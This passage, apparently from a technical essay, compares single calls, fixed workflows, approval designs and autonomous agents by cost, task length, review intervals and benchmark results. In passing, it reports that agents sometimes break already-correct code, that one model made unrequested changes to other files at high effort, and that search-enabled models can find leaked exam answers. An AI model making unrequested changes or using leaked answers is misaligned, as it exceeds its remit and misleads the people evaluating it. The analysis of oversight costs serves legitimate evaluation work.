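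Approvals of agents' actions have a similar weakness. In the 2026 permissions experiment described earlier, people accepted 40.3% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, so they stopped just under 60%. The invented approval design has an expected loss of $1, compared with $8 for the agent. If both designs propose equally many harmful actions, this implies that approvers stop seven out of eight. If they stopped only 60%, the expected loss would be about $3.20, and the architectural cost would rise from $28 to about $30.

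If each decision costs $3.50, including the interruption, an approver who stops 60% of harmful actions is worth the cost only at steps where the expected harm exceeds about $5.90. A $400 error would need at least a 1.5% chance of occurring at a step to justify approval there. Asking about every file the agent opens would cost far more than it saved, and could also make the approver less careful with the requests that matter.

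Too many warnings can lead people to dismiss correct ones. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Overriding is often reasonable because many alerts are irrelevant to the patient, so these figures don't measure how many correct warnings clinicians ignored. A high approval rate is equally ambiguous. The physicians who agreed with 91% of Doctronic's renewal recommendations may have been careless, or the recommendations may have been good.

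If an agent could recognise when it was likely to be wrong, a harness could ask for approval only in those cases. Rabanser and colleagues had agents rate their confidence after each task. In recent models, the average rating matched the success rate more closely. On the general-assistant tasks in GAIA, however, the ratings were no better than before at separating successes from failures, and in some of the newest models they were worse. A harness that relied on these ratings would still let many errors through.

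Waiting for approval can cause a loss. Suppose a thief spends $30 a minute on a stolen card, and a request to freeze it waits 20 minutes for a reviewer. The delay costs $600. If wrongly freezing an honest customer's card costs $40, freezing every flagged card at once is cheaper than waiting for review whenever more than one in 16 is really stolen, even if the reviewer never makes a mistake. An evaluator can count such a loss as delay or as harm, but not both.

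### Records for a fair comparison

To compare losses per task, an evaluator would need records of every run in each design, including runs without incidents. Each record should note whether the system had the opportunity to do a particular kind of harm and how many steps the run took, since errors can compound over a long task. For each harmful action, the record should show when it happened, when someone noticed it, when someone reversed it, and how many hours and how much money the repair took. The evaluator should apply the same definition of harm to mistakes by agents, programmers and approvers.

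Random audits would help correct for unreported errors. An auditor who reads 3,000 randomly chosen runs without finding any harm can be 95% confident that the rate of detectable harm is below 0.1%. Below that rate, the expected loss is at most $0.40 a task if each error costs $400, but could be as high as $20 if each costs $20,000. For approval designs, the planted faulty proposals mentioned earlier would show how many errors approvers miss.

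No single company is likely to have enough runs to measure the rarest losses. Companies could pool their records if they also reported how much they used each system. Aviation already uses failure rates as safety targets, and Rabanser and colleagues cite a US target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Where pooled records are too sparse, evaluators could estimate the chance of a harmful action from near misses and tests in isolated copies of real systems, and its cost from insurance claims or repair bills. They should report the loss per task with and without the largest incident to show how much the estimate depends on that one event.

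## How the gap changes with the length of the task

A longer task gives an unsupervised agent more chances to make a mistake that spoils the result. It also means more work for a person who must approve each step. Architectural cost can therefore rise or fall with length, depending on how often the agent errs, whether it can recover, and how much work each check takes.

### METR's time horizon

The usual measure of a task's length is how long a skilled person needs to do it. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, used it to define the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean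 of the successful times. It then runs an agent six times on every task, scores the results automatically, and fits a logistic curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds on a task that takes a person t minutes. A higher α means a more capable agent, and a higher β means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which p equals 50% and 80%. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, as the forum user tdo noted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). These imply a β of about 0.56, so each doubling of a task's length cut GPT-5's odds of success by about 43%.

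The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

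Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Growth has since sped up. METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year.

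The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. METR's February 2026 estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%. Participants in a forum discussion, *METR Time Horizons*, were puzzled that the two had diverged after years of moving together, and one suggested that noise had inflated the recent 50% figures. For a user who needs reliable work, the horizon at 80% or a higher success rate is more useful. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

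### How far to trust the horizons

The trend is more certain than any single value. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-ran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, and counting their failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

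The data are weakest for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that its January task set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. METR warned that any value above 16 hours was unreliable with that set. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, and adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. The November update added much longer tasks, but their human times are also estimates.

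The estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the curve fitted to the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* explains that the model failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range, which pulled the fitted curve down at shorter lengths. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to fit a flexible curve in place of the straight line in log₂ t. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rises steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also note that 29% of the human times were expert estimates, because METR had no valid timings for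 those tasks.

Critics object, for example in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, that METR's tasks are unrealistic. METR accepts that they are cleaner than most paid work, with complete instructions and automatic scoring. Its update included some tasks that depend on judgement, and models did badly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

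Time horizons measured inside AI companies are much shorter than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that agents used in its own research completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks without human help, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). On that work, the 50% horizon would be a few hours at most, not a week. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares 80% horizons. Extending METR's trend with a separate index of AI capability gives 26.7 hours for the best model in September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal estimates at about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam matched the models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Part of the remaining difference may come from internal tasks that were impossible as written, since a few of those can keep any agent below 80%.

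### A horizon for a bounded design

METR has measured agents, in harnesses such as ReAct and Claude Code, but has not run a fixed workflow or a single model call on the same tasks, so its results do not measure the performance gap between agentic and non-agentic designs. METR also leaves out work that divides easily into independent parts, which is probably where a fixed workflow would do best. For example, it would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

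*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* comes closest to measuring a bounded design. It covers questions that the model had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. The estimated horizon was about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour, but it depends heavily on an assumption about longer tasks. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so the paper added ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on them. Without those, the estimate was 150 minutes. The test also removed the model's written reasoning and used different tasks from METR's, so the difference between 19 minutes and a work week is not a measure of the performance lost by using a bounded design.

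An evaluator could estimate that cost by running a workflow on METR's tasks with the same model and fitting a second curve. Suppose the agent's horizon is eight hours, the workflow's is two hours, and both curves have GPT-5's β. Suppose also that a finished result is worth what a person would charge to produce it at $60 an hour.

| Task length | Agent succeeds | Workflow succeeds | Gap | Value of the gap |
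|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 84% | 10 points | $1.50 |
| 4 hours | 64% | 36% | 28 points | $66 |
| 40 hours | 21% | 8% | 13 points | $317 |

As tasks get longer, the gap in percentage points grows and then shrinks, because both designs succeed on most short tasks and fail on most long ones. The gap in dollars keeps growing, because a week of work is worth more than 15 minutes of it. Two evaluators with the same curves could therefore disagree about whether the gap widens with length.

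### Compounding errors

If every step of a task succeeds with probability p, and nobody repairs a mistake, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 90% of ten-step tasks, 37% of hundred-step tasks and 5% of three-hundred-step tasks.

The philosopher Toby Ord applied this idea to METR's data in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

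p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The half-life h is the 50% horizon. Under the formula, the 80% horizon is about a third of h and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. For GPT-5, the 99% horizon would be two minutes. Ord presented the half-life model as a tentative fit and noted that people's success rates seemed to fall more slowly than it predicts, perhaps because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes.

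METR's estimates for GPT-5 do not quite follow Ord's formula, because success falls faster than the formula predicts on short tasks and more slowly on long ones. A constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR found 25 minutes. At eight hours, it predicts a success rate of 9%, but METR's fitted curve gives 26%. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch is also hard to reconcile with a constant failure rate, under which a 30-minute task should offer 15 times as many chances to fail as a 2-minute one.

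Differences between tasks could explain much of this. GPT-5's failures on tasks of around two hours were concentrated on particular tasks, as were those of the desktop agents described earlier. Random errors at each step would not produce that pattern. A model can therefore succeed at long tasks that suit it far more often than pⁿ suggests, yet fail some short ones every time. The formula can still help decide how often someone should check an agent's work, provided that e, the chance of an error at each step, is estimated from similar tasks.

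### How often to review

Suppose an agent works for k steps and then a person reviews the result. Each step costs c and each review costs R, so one attempt at the block costs kc + R. The block has no errors with probability (1 − e)^k. If the reviewer finds a fault, the agent redoes the whole block, so it needs an average of 1/(1 − e)^k attempts. The expected cost of each step is then

C(k) = (c + R/k) / (1 − e)^k

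Frequent reviews raise the review cost per step (R/k), and infrequent ones make it more likely that the agent has to redo a long block. If each step costs $0.50 (c), each review costs $5 (R) and the agent makes errors on 1% of steps (e), reviewing every step brings the total to $5.56 a step. Reviewing about every 27 steps is cheapest, at $0.90 a step. If the error rate is only 0.1%, the cheapest interval is about 95 steps, at $0.61 a step.

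When errors are rare, the best interval between reviews is roughly √(R/ce). Because of the square root, an agent that makes a tenth as many errors still needs review about a third as often. Halving the error rate doubles the time horizon under Ord's formula, but lengthens the interval by only about 40%.

The table shows the expected cost of whole tasks when the error rate is 1%.

| Steps in the task | Review every step | Review at the best interval | Review only at the end |
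|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $56 | $11 | $11 |
| 100 | $556 | $90 | $150 |
| 300 | $1,667 | $270 | $3,161 |
| 1,000 | $5,556 | $899 | $11.7 million |

Reviewing an agent's work only at the end costs less than reviewing every step on tasks of up to about 235 steps, and more on longer tasks. With an error rate of 0.1%, this threshold rises to about 2,400 steps. The architectural cost of step-by-step review therefore grows with task length at first, then shrinks and becomes negative. On very short tasks, the effort of briefing an agent can cancel its advantage, as in the Perplexity break-even calculation.

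Reviewing at intervals is never worse than reviewing every step or only at the end, because the reviewer can choose any interval, including those two. For tasks of about 38 steps or more, at least one review before the end is worthwhile. This design falls between an approval design and an autonomous agent, because the model chooses its actions between reviews and a person decides at each review whether the work continues.

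The formula makes several assumptions:

- Errors are independent and equally likely at every step.
- The reviewer catches every fault, at the same cost however long the block is.
- Nobody has to wait for the reviewer.
- The agent starts a faulty block again from the beginning, and doing so undoes the damage.

Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. If the reviewer also spends $0.10 reading the record of each step, the best interval falls only slightly, to 25 steps, and the cost rises to $1.03. If the reviewer can point to the faulty step, the agent can keep the work before it, which favours longer blocks. The last assumption matters most because an agent cannot take back a payment or an email by starting again. A person may therefore need to approve those actions beforehand, even when reviews of other work are far apart.

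An automatic test can sometimes replace the reviewer. If the test costs $0.05 and is as thorough as a person, the agent should run it every three steps, and the cost falls to $0.53 a step. Cheap tests favour fixed workflows, which can run one after each stage, but an agent can run the same tests itself.

### Agents that repair their own errors

An agent that notices its own mistakes has a lower effective error rate. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) provide unusually direct evidence of how often agents do this. They saved the code after every step of coding agents' runs on SWE-bench tasks and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each saved version. The agents never saw the results.

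Among runs that reached a correct patch, the first edit was correct in 38% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. In the rest, the agent fixed its first edit later. On the harder issues in SWE-bench Pro, the model Seed-OSS needed an average of 3.6 versions to reach a correct patch. Without self-repair, 62% of its successful runs would have failed.

The agents often kept working after their code was correct. In the main experiments, the median successful run took 35% to 60% of its steps after that point, mostly to run tests and inspect files. In 4% to 39% of the runs that reached a correct patch, the agent then broke it. It usually repaired the damage, but 1% to 8% of the runs ended with a wrong answer that stopping earlier would have avoided.

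Checking is therefore useful but expensive. Suppose it takes up 35% of an agent's steps and reduces the error rate from 1% to 0.1%. The cost of each productive step then rises from $0.50 to $0.77. The best review interval rises from 27 productive steps to 77, but the total cost stays at $0.90 per productive step, so the user has replaced human time with computation without saving money. Self-checking would be worth more if reviews cost more than $5 or if reviewers were hard to find.

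### Whether human time predicts difficulty

Agents look much less useful on long desktop tasks than on long software tasks. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested agents on 108 desktop tasks, such as submitting an expense claim with evidence from emails, bank records and an earlier report. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks at about $72 an attempt, or roughly $350 for each completed task. A person paid $60 an hour would do the median task for about $96.

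Success fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of tasks that take around two and a half hours, and none completed any of the longest. But the time a person needs only partly predicted success, because the agents also failed most of the short tasks and often struggled with work that people found easy. Length in hours is also a poor way to compare different kinds of work. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of many hours on METR's software tasks, while newer Claude models fall far short of 50% on desktop tasks of under 45 minutes.

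The failures also appeared to be correlated. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available partial credit, and tasks averaged 27 scored checkpoints. If it had passed each checkpoint independently at about that rate, it would almost never have completed a whole task, but it completed a fifth of them. The agents tended to lose track of a stated constraint, miss a message that arrived partway through, or guess when they should have asked the user. They spent under 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing errors, far less than the coding agents spent on checking. Desktop tasks rarely come with a test suite that the agent can run.

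Tasks can also be long without being varied. *OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 repetitive tasks of roughly 50 to 200 steps, such as entering a stack of receipts into one expense report. The best agent, which used GPT-5.4, scored 68% on the easier tasks and 51% on the harder ones, which take people more steps. Its score dropped by 12 to 22 points between the two groups, depending on the type of work, while people's scores dropped by 6 to 12.

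When Wu and colleagues used a program to split the work and give each receipt to a separate agent, results got worse, even though a task that repeats the same routine seems ideal for a fixed workflow. All the agents worked in the same form, so a receipt entered in the wrong place could displace the next one and make the final total wrong. Splitting a long task limits compounding only if something catches an error before the next part begins. Results improved when a person demonstrated the routine on a few receipts. The demonstration takes the same effort whether the stack holds ten receipts or a hundred, so the effort per receipt falls as the task gets longer.

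Wang and colleagues argue against using human time at all, because it mixes the difficulty of a task with the ability of the people who were timed. They measure complexity by the number of distinct steps in a task, after merging repeated clicks and keystrokes into meaningful actions. An agent's level of autonomy is then the highest complexity k at which its success rate SR(k) meets a chosen threshold H:

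Autonomy = max {k : SR(k) ≥ H}

The same agent would have two different levels if the threshold were 95% for payments and 50% for first drafts. If a task is too complex for the level required, one recommendation is to split it into simpler tasks. An evaluator could apply the definition to a workflow as easily as to an agent and compare their levels.

Their measure derives the steps from records of agents' runs, so an agent's roundabout method could make a task seem more complex. To check the scale, they asked a language model to compare tasks at neighbouring levels, and its answers matched the ranking 82.6% of the time. Outside computing, business and office work, few of the tasks had a complexity above 6, so the scale provides little evidence yet about long tasks in other fields. It also leaves out the dependencies between steps, which caused much of the trouble in OS-Marathon. Until one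 measure clearly predicts success better, a comparison of architectures should report human time, the number of steps and the type of work.

### Large rewrites with little human time

Engineers have already used agents for software projects much longer than any of these tests. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner, the creator of the JavaScript tool Bun, described how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, according to Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026). One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and put the AI bill at about $120,000. That would pay one person for about a year at $60 an hour. But the engineer estimated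 that the project would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

Nobody could have approved this work step by step. Even at 500 lines an hour, one person would need 1,070 hours, or about 27 working weeks, to read the new version of Bun. Automatic checking made both projects possible. The new program had to behave like the old one, so software could compare the two and send the agents back to fix any differences. In the formula, R was close to zero for most checks, and the engineers could concentrate on problems that the tests did not settle.

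Both projects succeeded, and abandoned rewrites attract less publicity. Neither project tried a bounded design, such as a fixed workflow that translates one file at a time and runs the tests after each. That might have handled much of the code, but it would have had trouble where a change in one file required changes in many others. Most long tasks also lack an existing version to test against. A new product design or research plan may take just as long, but a person has to judge whether it is any good.

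## Reasoning models that search within a single call

A single call used to mean one attempt at an answer. The harness had to request any further attempt, check or revision, as Agentless did when it collected 40 candidate patches for each issue. Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which can make several attempts, checking and correcting them, before they answer. A user who chooses a single call therefore gives up less performance than before. How much less depends on whether the task requires anything that is not in the prompt.

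### How models learned to backtrack

Developers teach this with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several complete answers to the same problem, the program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. In a common version of the method, an answer with reward rᵢ gets the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where r̄ is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each correct answer gets a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of everything in the correct answers, including any wrong turns that the model went on to correct. Nobody grades the intermediate steps. An answer that starts badly and recovers earns as much as one that was right from the start, so the model learns to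 check its work and change course.

*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to software repair. Llama 3.3 70B received an issue and the full text of the relevant files, and had to write a patch. A badly formatted answer scored −1, and any other answer scored between 0 and 1, depending on how closely its text matched the developer's patch. The trained model began to reconsider its first assumptions and compare alternatives without being programmed to. In one issue, a program lost the single quotation marks in to-do comments. The model first examined a line in one constructor (code that sets up a new object), ruled it out, and then located the fault in a second constructor.

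This allowed Wei and colleagues to remove steps from the harness. Agentless Mini, their version of Agentless, picks only the files and leaves the search within them to the call that writes the patch. The model's 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified still depended on a harness that had it generate 500 patches per issue and used tests to choose one.

### One problem solved both ways

A puzzle illustrates the search that moved from the harness into the call. The task is to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, using each number once with ordinary arithmetic.

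A harness might use one call to ask the model for five possible first steps, then five more to rate them, and keep the best two. It then asks for five continuations of each, rates those ten, and again keeps two. Two final calls try to finish the calculation, and code checks the arithmetic, for a total of 20 calls. The correct first step is 8 ÷ 3, which looks unpromising next to 3 × 8 = 24. If the rating call scores it too low, the harness discards it and later calls can't recover it.

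A reasoning model can do the same search in one answer. It might start with 3 × 8 = 24, find no way to use the remaining 3 and 8 without changing the total, and start over. It might then try fractions, find that 3 − 8/3 = 1/3 and 8 ÷ 1/3 = 24, and check that it has used each number once. The model can return to any earlier idea because all of them are still in the text it is reading. It can also spend more effort on the promising ones, an advantage Gwern called choosing what to compute. The harness's remaining advantage is that it can run several calls at once, while a long answer has to be written in order.

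The puzzle suits a single call because the prompt contains everything needed to solve it. In the refund case, the model cannot find a second order that the clerk forgot to paste in, or issue the refund, just by reasoning. A model can predict whether a patch will pass a test, but only running the test will show whether it does. Reasoning can therefore replace a search over ideas, but it cannot supply missing facts, produce test results or change anything in the outside world.

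### Kimi-Dev in a pipeline

Kimi-Dev, a model with 72 billion parameters, is an example of how much work is left for a pipeline when its model reasons well. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Kimi-Dev*) trained it from the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 to fix bugs and to write tests that reproduce them. Both jobs consist of finding the right file and then editing it, and each step is a single-turn problem.

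Kimi-Dev first trained on about 150 billion tokens, mostly from GitHub issues and code changes. It then learned to reason at length by imitating solutions from DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model. Reinforcement learning came last and covered only the editing step. A patch earned a reward of 1 if it passed all the issue's tests and 0 otherwise. Yang and colleagues initially left out problems that the model had failed in all 16 attempts, because identical rewards don't show which answers are better, and added them back as the model improved. Its answers grew longer as its pass rate rose. This is weaker evidence than SWE-RL's results that reinforcement learning teaches models to reflect, because Kimi-Dev had already learned to do so by imitating R1.

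In use, the model writes 40 patches and 40 tests for each issue. The program discards tests that do not fail on the original code and runs the rest against every patch. Each patch's score is

S = (failures fixed / all failures) + (passes kept / all passes)

with the counts added up over all the remaining tests. A patch that fixes 45 of 50 failures and keeps 198 of 200 passes scores 0.90 + 0.99 = 1.89. The program submits the patch with the highest score.

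The pipeline resolved 48.0% of Verified with one patch and one test, which left the program nothing to choose between. With 40 of each, it resolved 60.4%, so repetition and selection outside the call added 12.4 percentage points. Choosing among three patches with three tests worked better than a majority vote among 40 patches, so the test results mattered more than the number of attempts. Better selection could have added more, because at least one of 30 attempts was correct for 73.8% of the issues.

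Yang and colleagues list other models' results in similar pipelines. All used 40 patches and 40 tests except Llama3-SWE-RL, the model from SWE-RL.

| Model | Parameters | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-SWE-RL | 70 billion | 41.0% |
| Seed1.5-Thinking | 200 billion | 47.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | Not published | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 671 billion | 49.2% |
| OpenAI o3-mini, high effort | Not published | 49.3% |
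| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not published | 50.8% |
| MiniMax-M1 | 456 billion | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 671 billion | 57.6% |
| SWE-Swiss | 32 billion | 58.2% |
| Kimi-Dev | 72 billion | 60.4% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the only non-reasoning model of these, yet it did slightly better than o1, o3-mini and the first version of R1. Reasoning at length was evidently not enough to improve a pipeline's results. The two best models were both trained on the pipeline's own steps, and SWE-Swiss matched the later R1 with about a twentieth of its parameters. The top three are within 14 issues of one another, so their order could be due to chance.

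Agents were further ahead by then. GPT-5 resolved 74.9% in OpenAI's agent harness, 14.5 points more than Kimi-Dev, but the models differ too much for that gap to measure the effect of architecture. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the only model that Yang and colleagues list in both kinds of harness, and its two scores are nearly tied, as described earlier.

### Kimi-Dev as an agent

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned Kimi-Dev on 5,016 recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet working in SWE-agent. As an agent, Kimi-Dev resolved 48.6% of Verified issues in one attempt, almost the same as the pipeline with one patch. The pipeline's 60.4% is not a fair comparison because it had 40 patches to choose from. At least one of the agent's ten attempts succeeded on 74.0% of issues, slightly more than the pipeline achieved with 30 attempts. Because the fine-tuning changed the model's weights, these figures do not isolate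 the effect of the architecture.

Kimi-Dev's developers fine-tuned earlier versions of the model on the same recordings to test whether the pipeline training had helped. The original Qwen model reached its best score after about 400 million tokens of recordings, and Kimi-Dev matched that score after about 8 million. Kimi-Dev still needed some agent training. Without any, it did worse in the agent harness than the version from before reinforcement learning, possibly because its training had fitted it too closely to the pipeline's format.

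The paper also counts how many of 1,500 runs, three per issue, contained a correct fix before the agent tested it. Kimi-Dev's first fix was correct in 605 runs, and further work raised the total by 113. For the version built from the original Qwen model, the figures were 484 and 94. Pipeline training therefore mostly improved what the model could work out before seeing a test result, adding 121 correct first fixes but only 19 later recoveries. Kimi-Dev's 113 recoveries, about 7.5% of its runs, roughly indicate how much testing and revising still contributed.

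### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

The most widely reported comparison of one model with and without tools uses Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of subjects. Each question has a known answer that a quick internet search should not find. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and many contributors describe the exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

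Without tools, the model answers in a single call. With tools, it decides what to search for, reads the results and can run code, so it works as an agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives scores with and without tools for three models. The scores for Claude Mythos Preview come from *Humanity’s Last Exam*, an online summary of Anthropic's results. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* reproduces DeepSeek's figures and GPT-5.5's score with tools, and There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam* lists GPT-5.5's score without them. Google published the Gemini 3 Pro figures when it released the model.

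| Model | Date | Without tools | With tools | Difference in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 37.5% | 45.8% | 8.3 | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Mid-2026 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | 16% |
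| DeepSeek V4 Flash | July 2026 | 37.8% | 51.5% | 13.7 | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | August 2026 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 10% |

The difference has shrunk for Anthropic's models, from 7.9 points to 4.1 in about five months, but not for every developer. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained more from tools in August 2026 than Gemini 3 Pro had the previous November. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the model's score with tools, 57.2%, but not without them.

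Nearly all of the change at Anthropic came from better answers without tools, since the score with tools rose by only 0.3 points. That rise may have been small partly because Anthropic tightened the test. Mythos Preview could use up to three million tokens and condense its earlier work, while Fable 5.1 was limited to one million and could not condense its work. Moonshot reported 70.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, so scores with tools had not reached a ceiling.

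HLE probably understates the value of tools, because its designers chose questions that a quick search would not answer. In two other tests in Anthropic's report, the benefit of tools varied widely with the task. On 49 recent research problems in mathematics, Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, scored 91.3% without tools and 93.9% with them, a difference of five answers in 196. On 100 questions about specialised charts, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without tools and 86.2% with them. The chart was in the prompt both times, but with tools the model could crop the image and analyse it with code, and thinking did not make up for the lack of that ability.

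Even a large difference on these tests is not entirely due to the architecture. A fixed workflow could crop every chart or run a search before the model starts, but nobody tested one.

Leaks and refusals can also change the scores. A model with a search tool may find the exam's answers online, so Anthropic blocks sites known to discuss them and marks any answer taken from such a source as wrong. Anthropic (2026) lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 53.1% to 53.0% after better checks found three more cases. In an outside test described in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scored 53% and refused 9% of the questions. If the testers counted refusals as errors, the model answered 58% of the rest correctly, close to Anthropic's figure without tools. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* adds that other leaderboards often mix scores on the full exam with scores on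 its text-only questions.

### A moving baseline and hidden tokens

Single calls have improved so quickly that a comparison with an agent can soon become misleading. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that o1, the best model at HLE's launch, scored 8.3%. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) lists a score of 20.3% for o3 without tools by July 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 needed tools to score 53.0% in February 2026, but Fable 5.1 reached 60.9% in a single call that September. An evaluator therefore has to rerun both the single call and the agent whenever the model changes.

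A single call can also be expensive. Developers charge for thinking tokens, the text of the model's working, even when they show users only a summary or nothing at all. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model took 231 seconds to begin its answer and then wrote 103 tokens a second. If it generated thinking tokens at the same speed, it produced about 24,000 of them before answering, which cost roughly 95 cents at $40 per million. A word count of the visible answer would miss these tokens. The wait would cost almost $39 at the $10 a minute that Zellinger and Thomson used in one example.

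Most reasoning models have an effort setting that controls how long they think, and it can change the cost more than the choice of model does. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task on a coding test at high effort and $44.70 at maximum effort. The model scored lower at maximum effort than at the setting just below it. Anthropic had seen a similar decline with Fable 5.1, which made more unrequested changes to other files at higher effort. These scores are for agents, but the effort setting also applies to single calls.

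Each design's cost-quality frontier should therefore include several effort settings. Anthropic plots its HLE scores this way, both with and without tools. OpenAI instead reports each model's best score across effort settings, without showing what that score cost.

### When a call becomes an agent

Many providers now let a model call tools while it reasons. The user sends one question and receives one answer, but the provider's software may run 30 searches in between. This is a single call if one counts the user's requests, even though the model chose every search and decided when it had read enough.

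A workable rule is that a system is a single call if no outside input can reach the model between the request and the final answer, however long the model thinks. Otherwise, the system's class depends on who decides what input the model gets.

| What the harness allows before the final answer | Class |
|---|---|
| The model only writes text | Single call |
| Prewritten code decides which tools and model calls to run | Fixed workflow |
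| The model chooses tool calls, and a person must accept each consequential one | Approval design |
| The model chooses tool calls, reads the results and decides when to stop | Autonomous agent |

Under this rule, Claude counts as a single call when it takes HLE without tools and as an agent when it takes HLE with tools. A program that always searches for the user's exact question and pastes in the first five results is a fixed workflow. Kimi-Dev's pipeline is also a fixed workflow, although each of its steps is a single call. The prompt that Yang and colleagues used for SWE-agent lists five recommended stages, from exploring the code to testing unusual cases. SWE-agent is still an agent because the harness does not enforce these stages, so the model can skip or repeat them.

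The rule depends on what the harness permits, because a model may use its tools on one question and not on the next. An evaluator should also report how often the model used them. If a provider secretly runs several lines of reasoning at once and merges them, an outsider cannot distinguish this from a single call. An evaluator can at best record the billed tokens and the waiting time.

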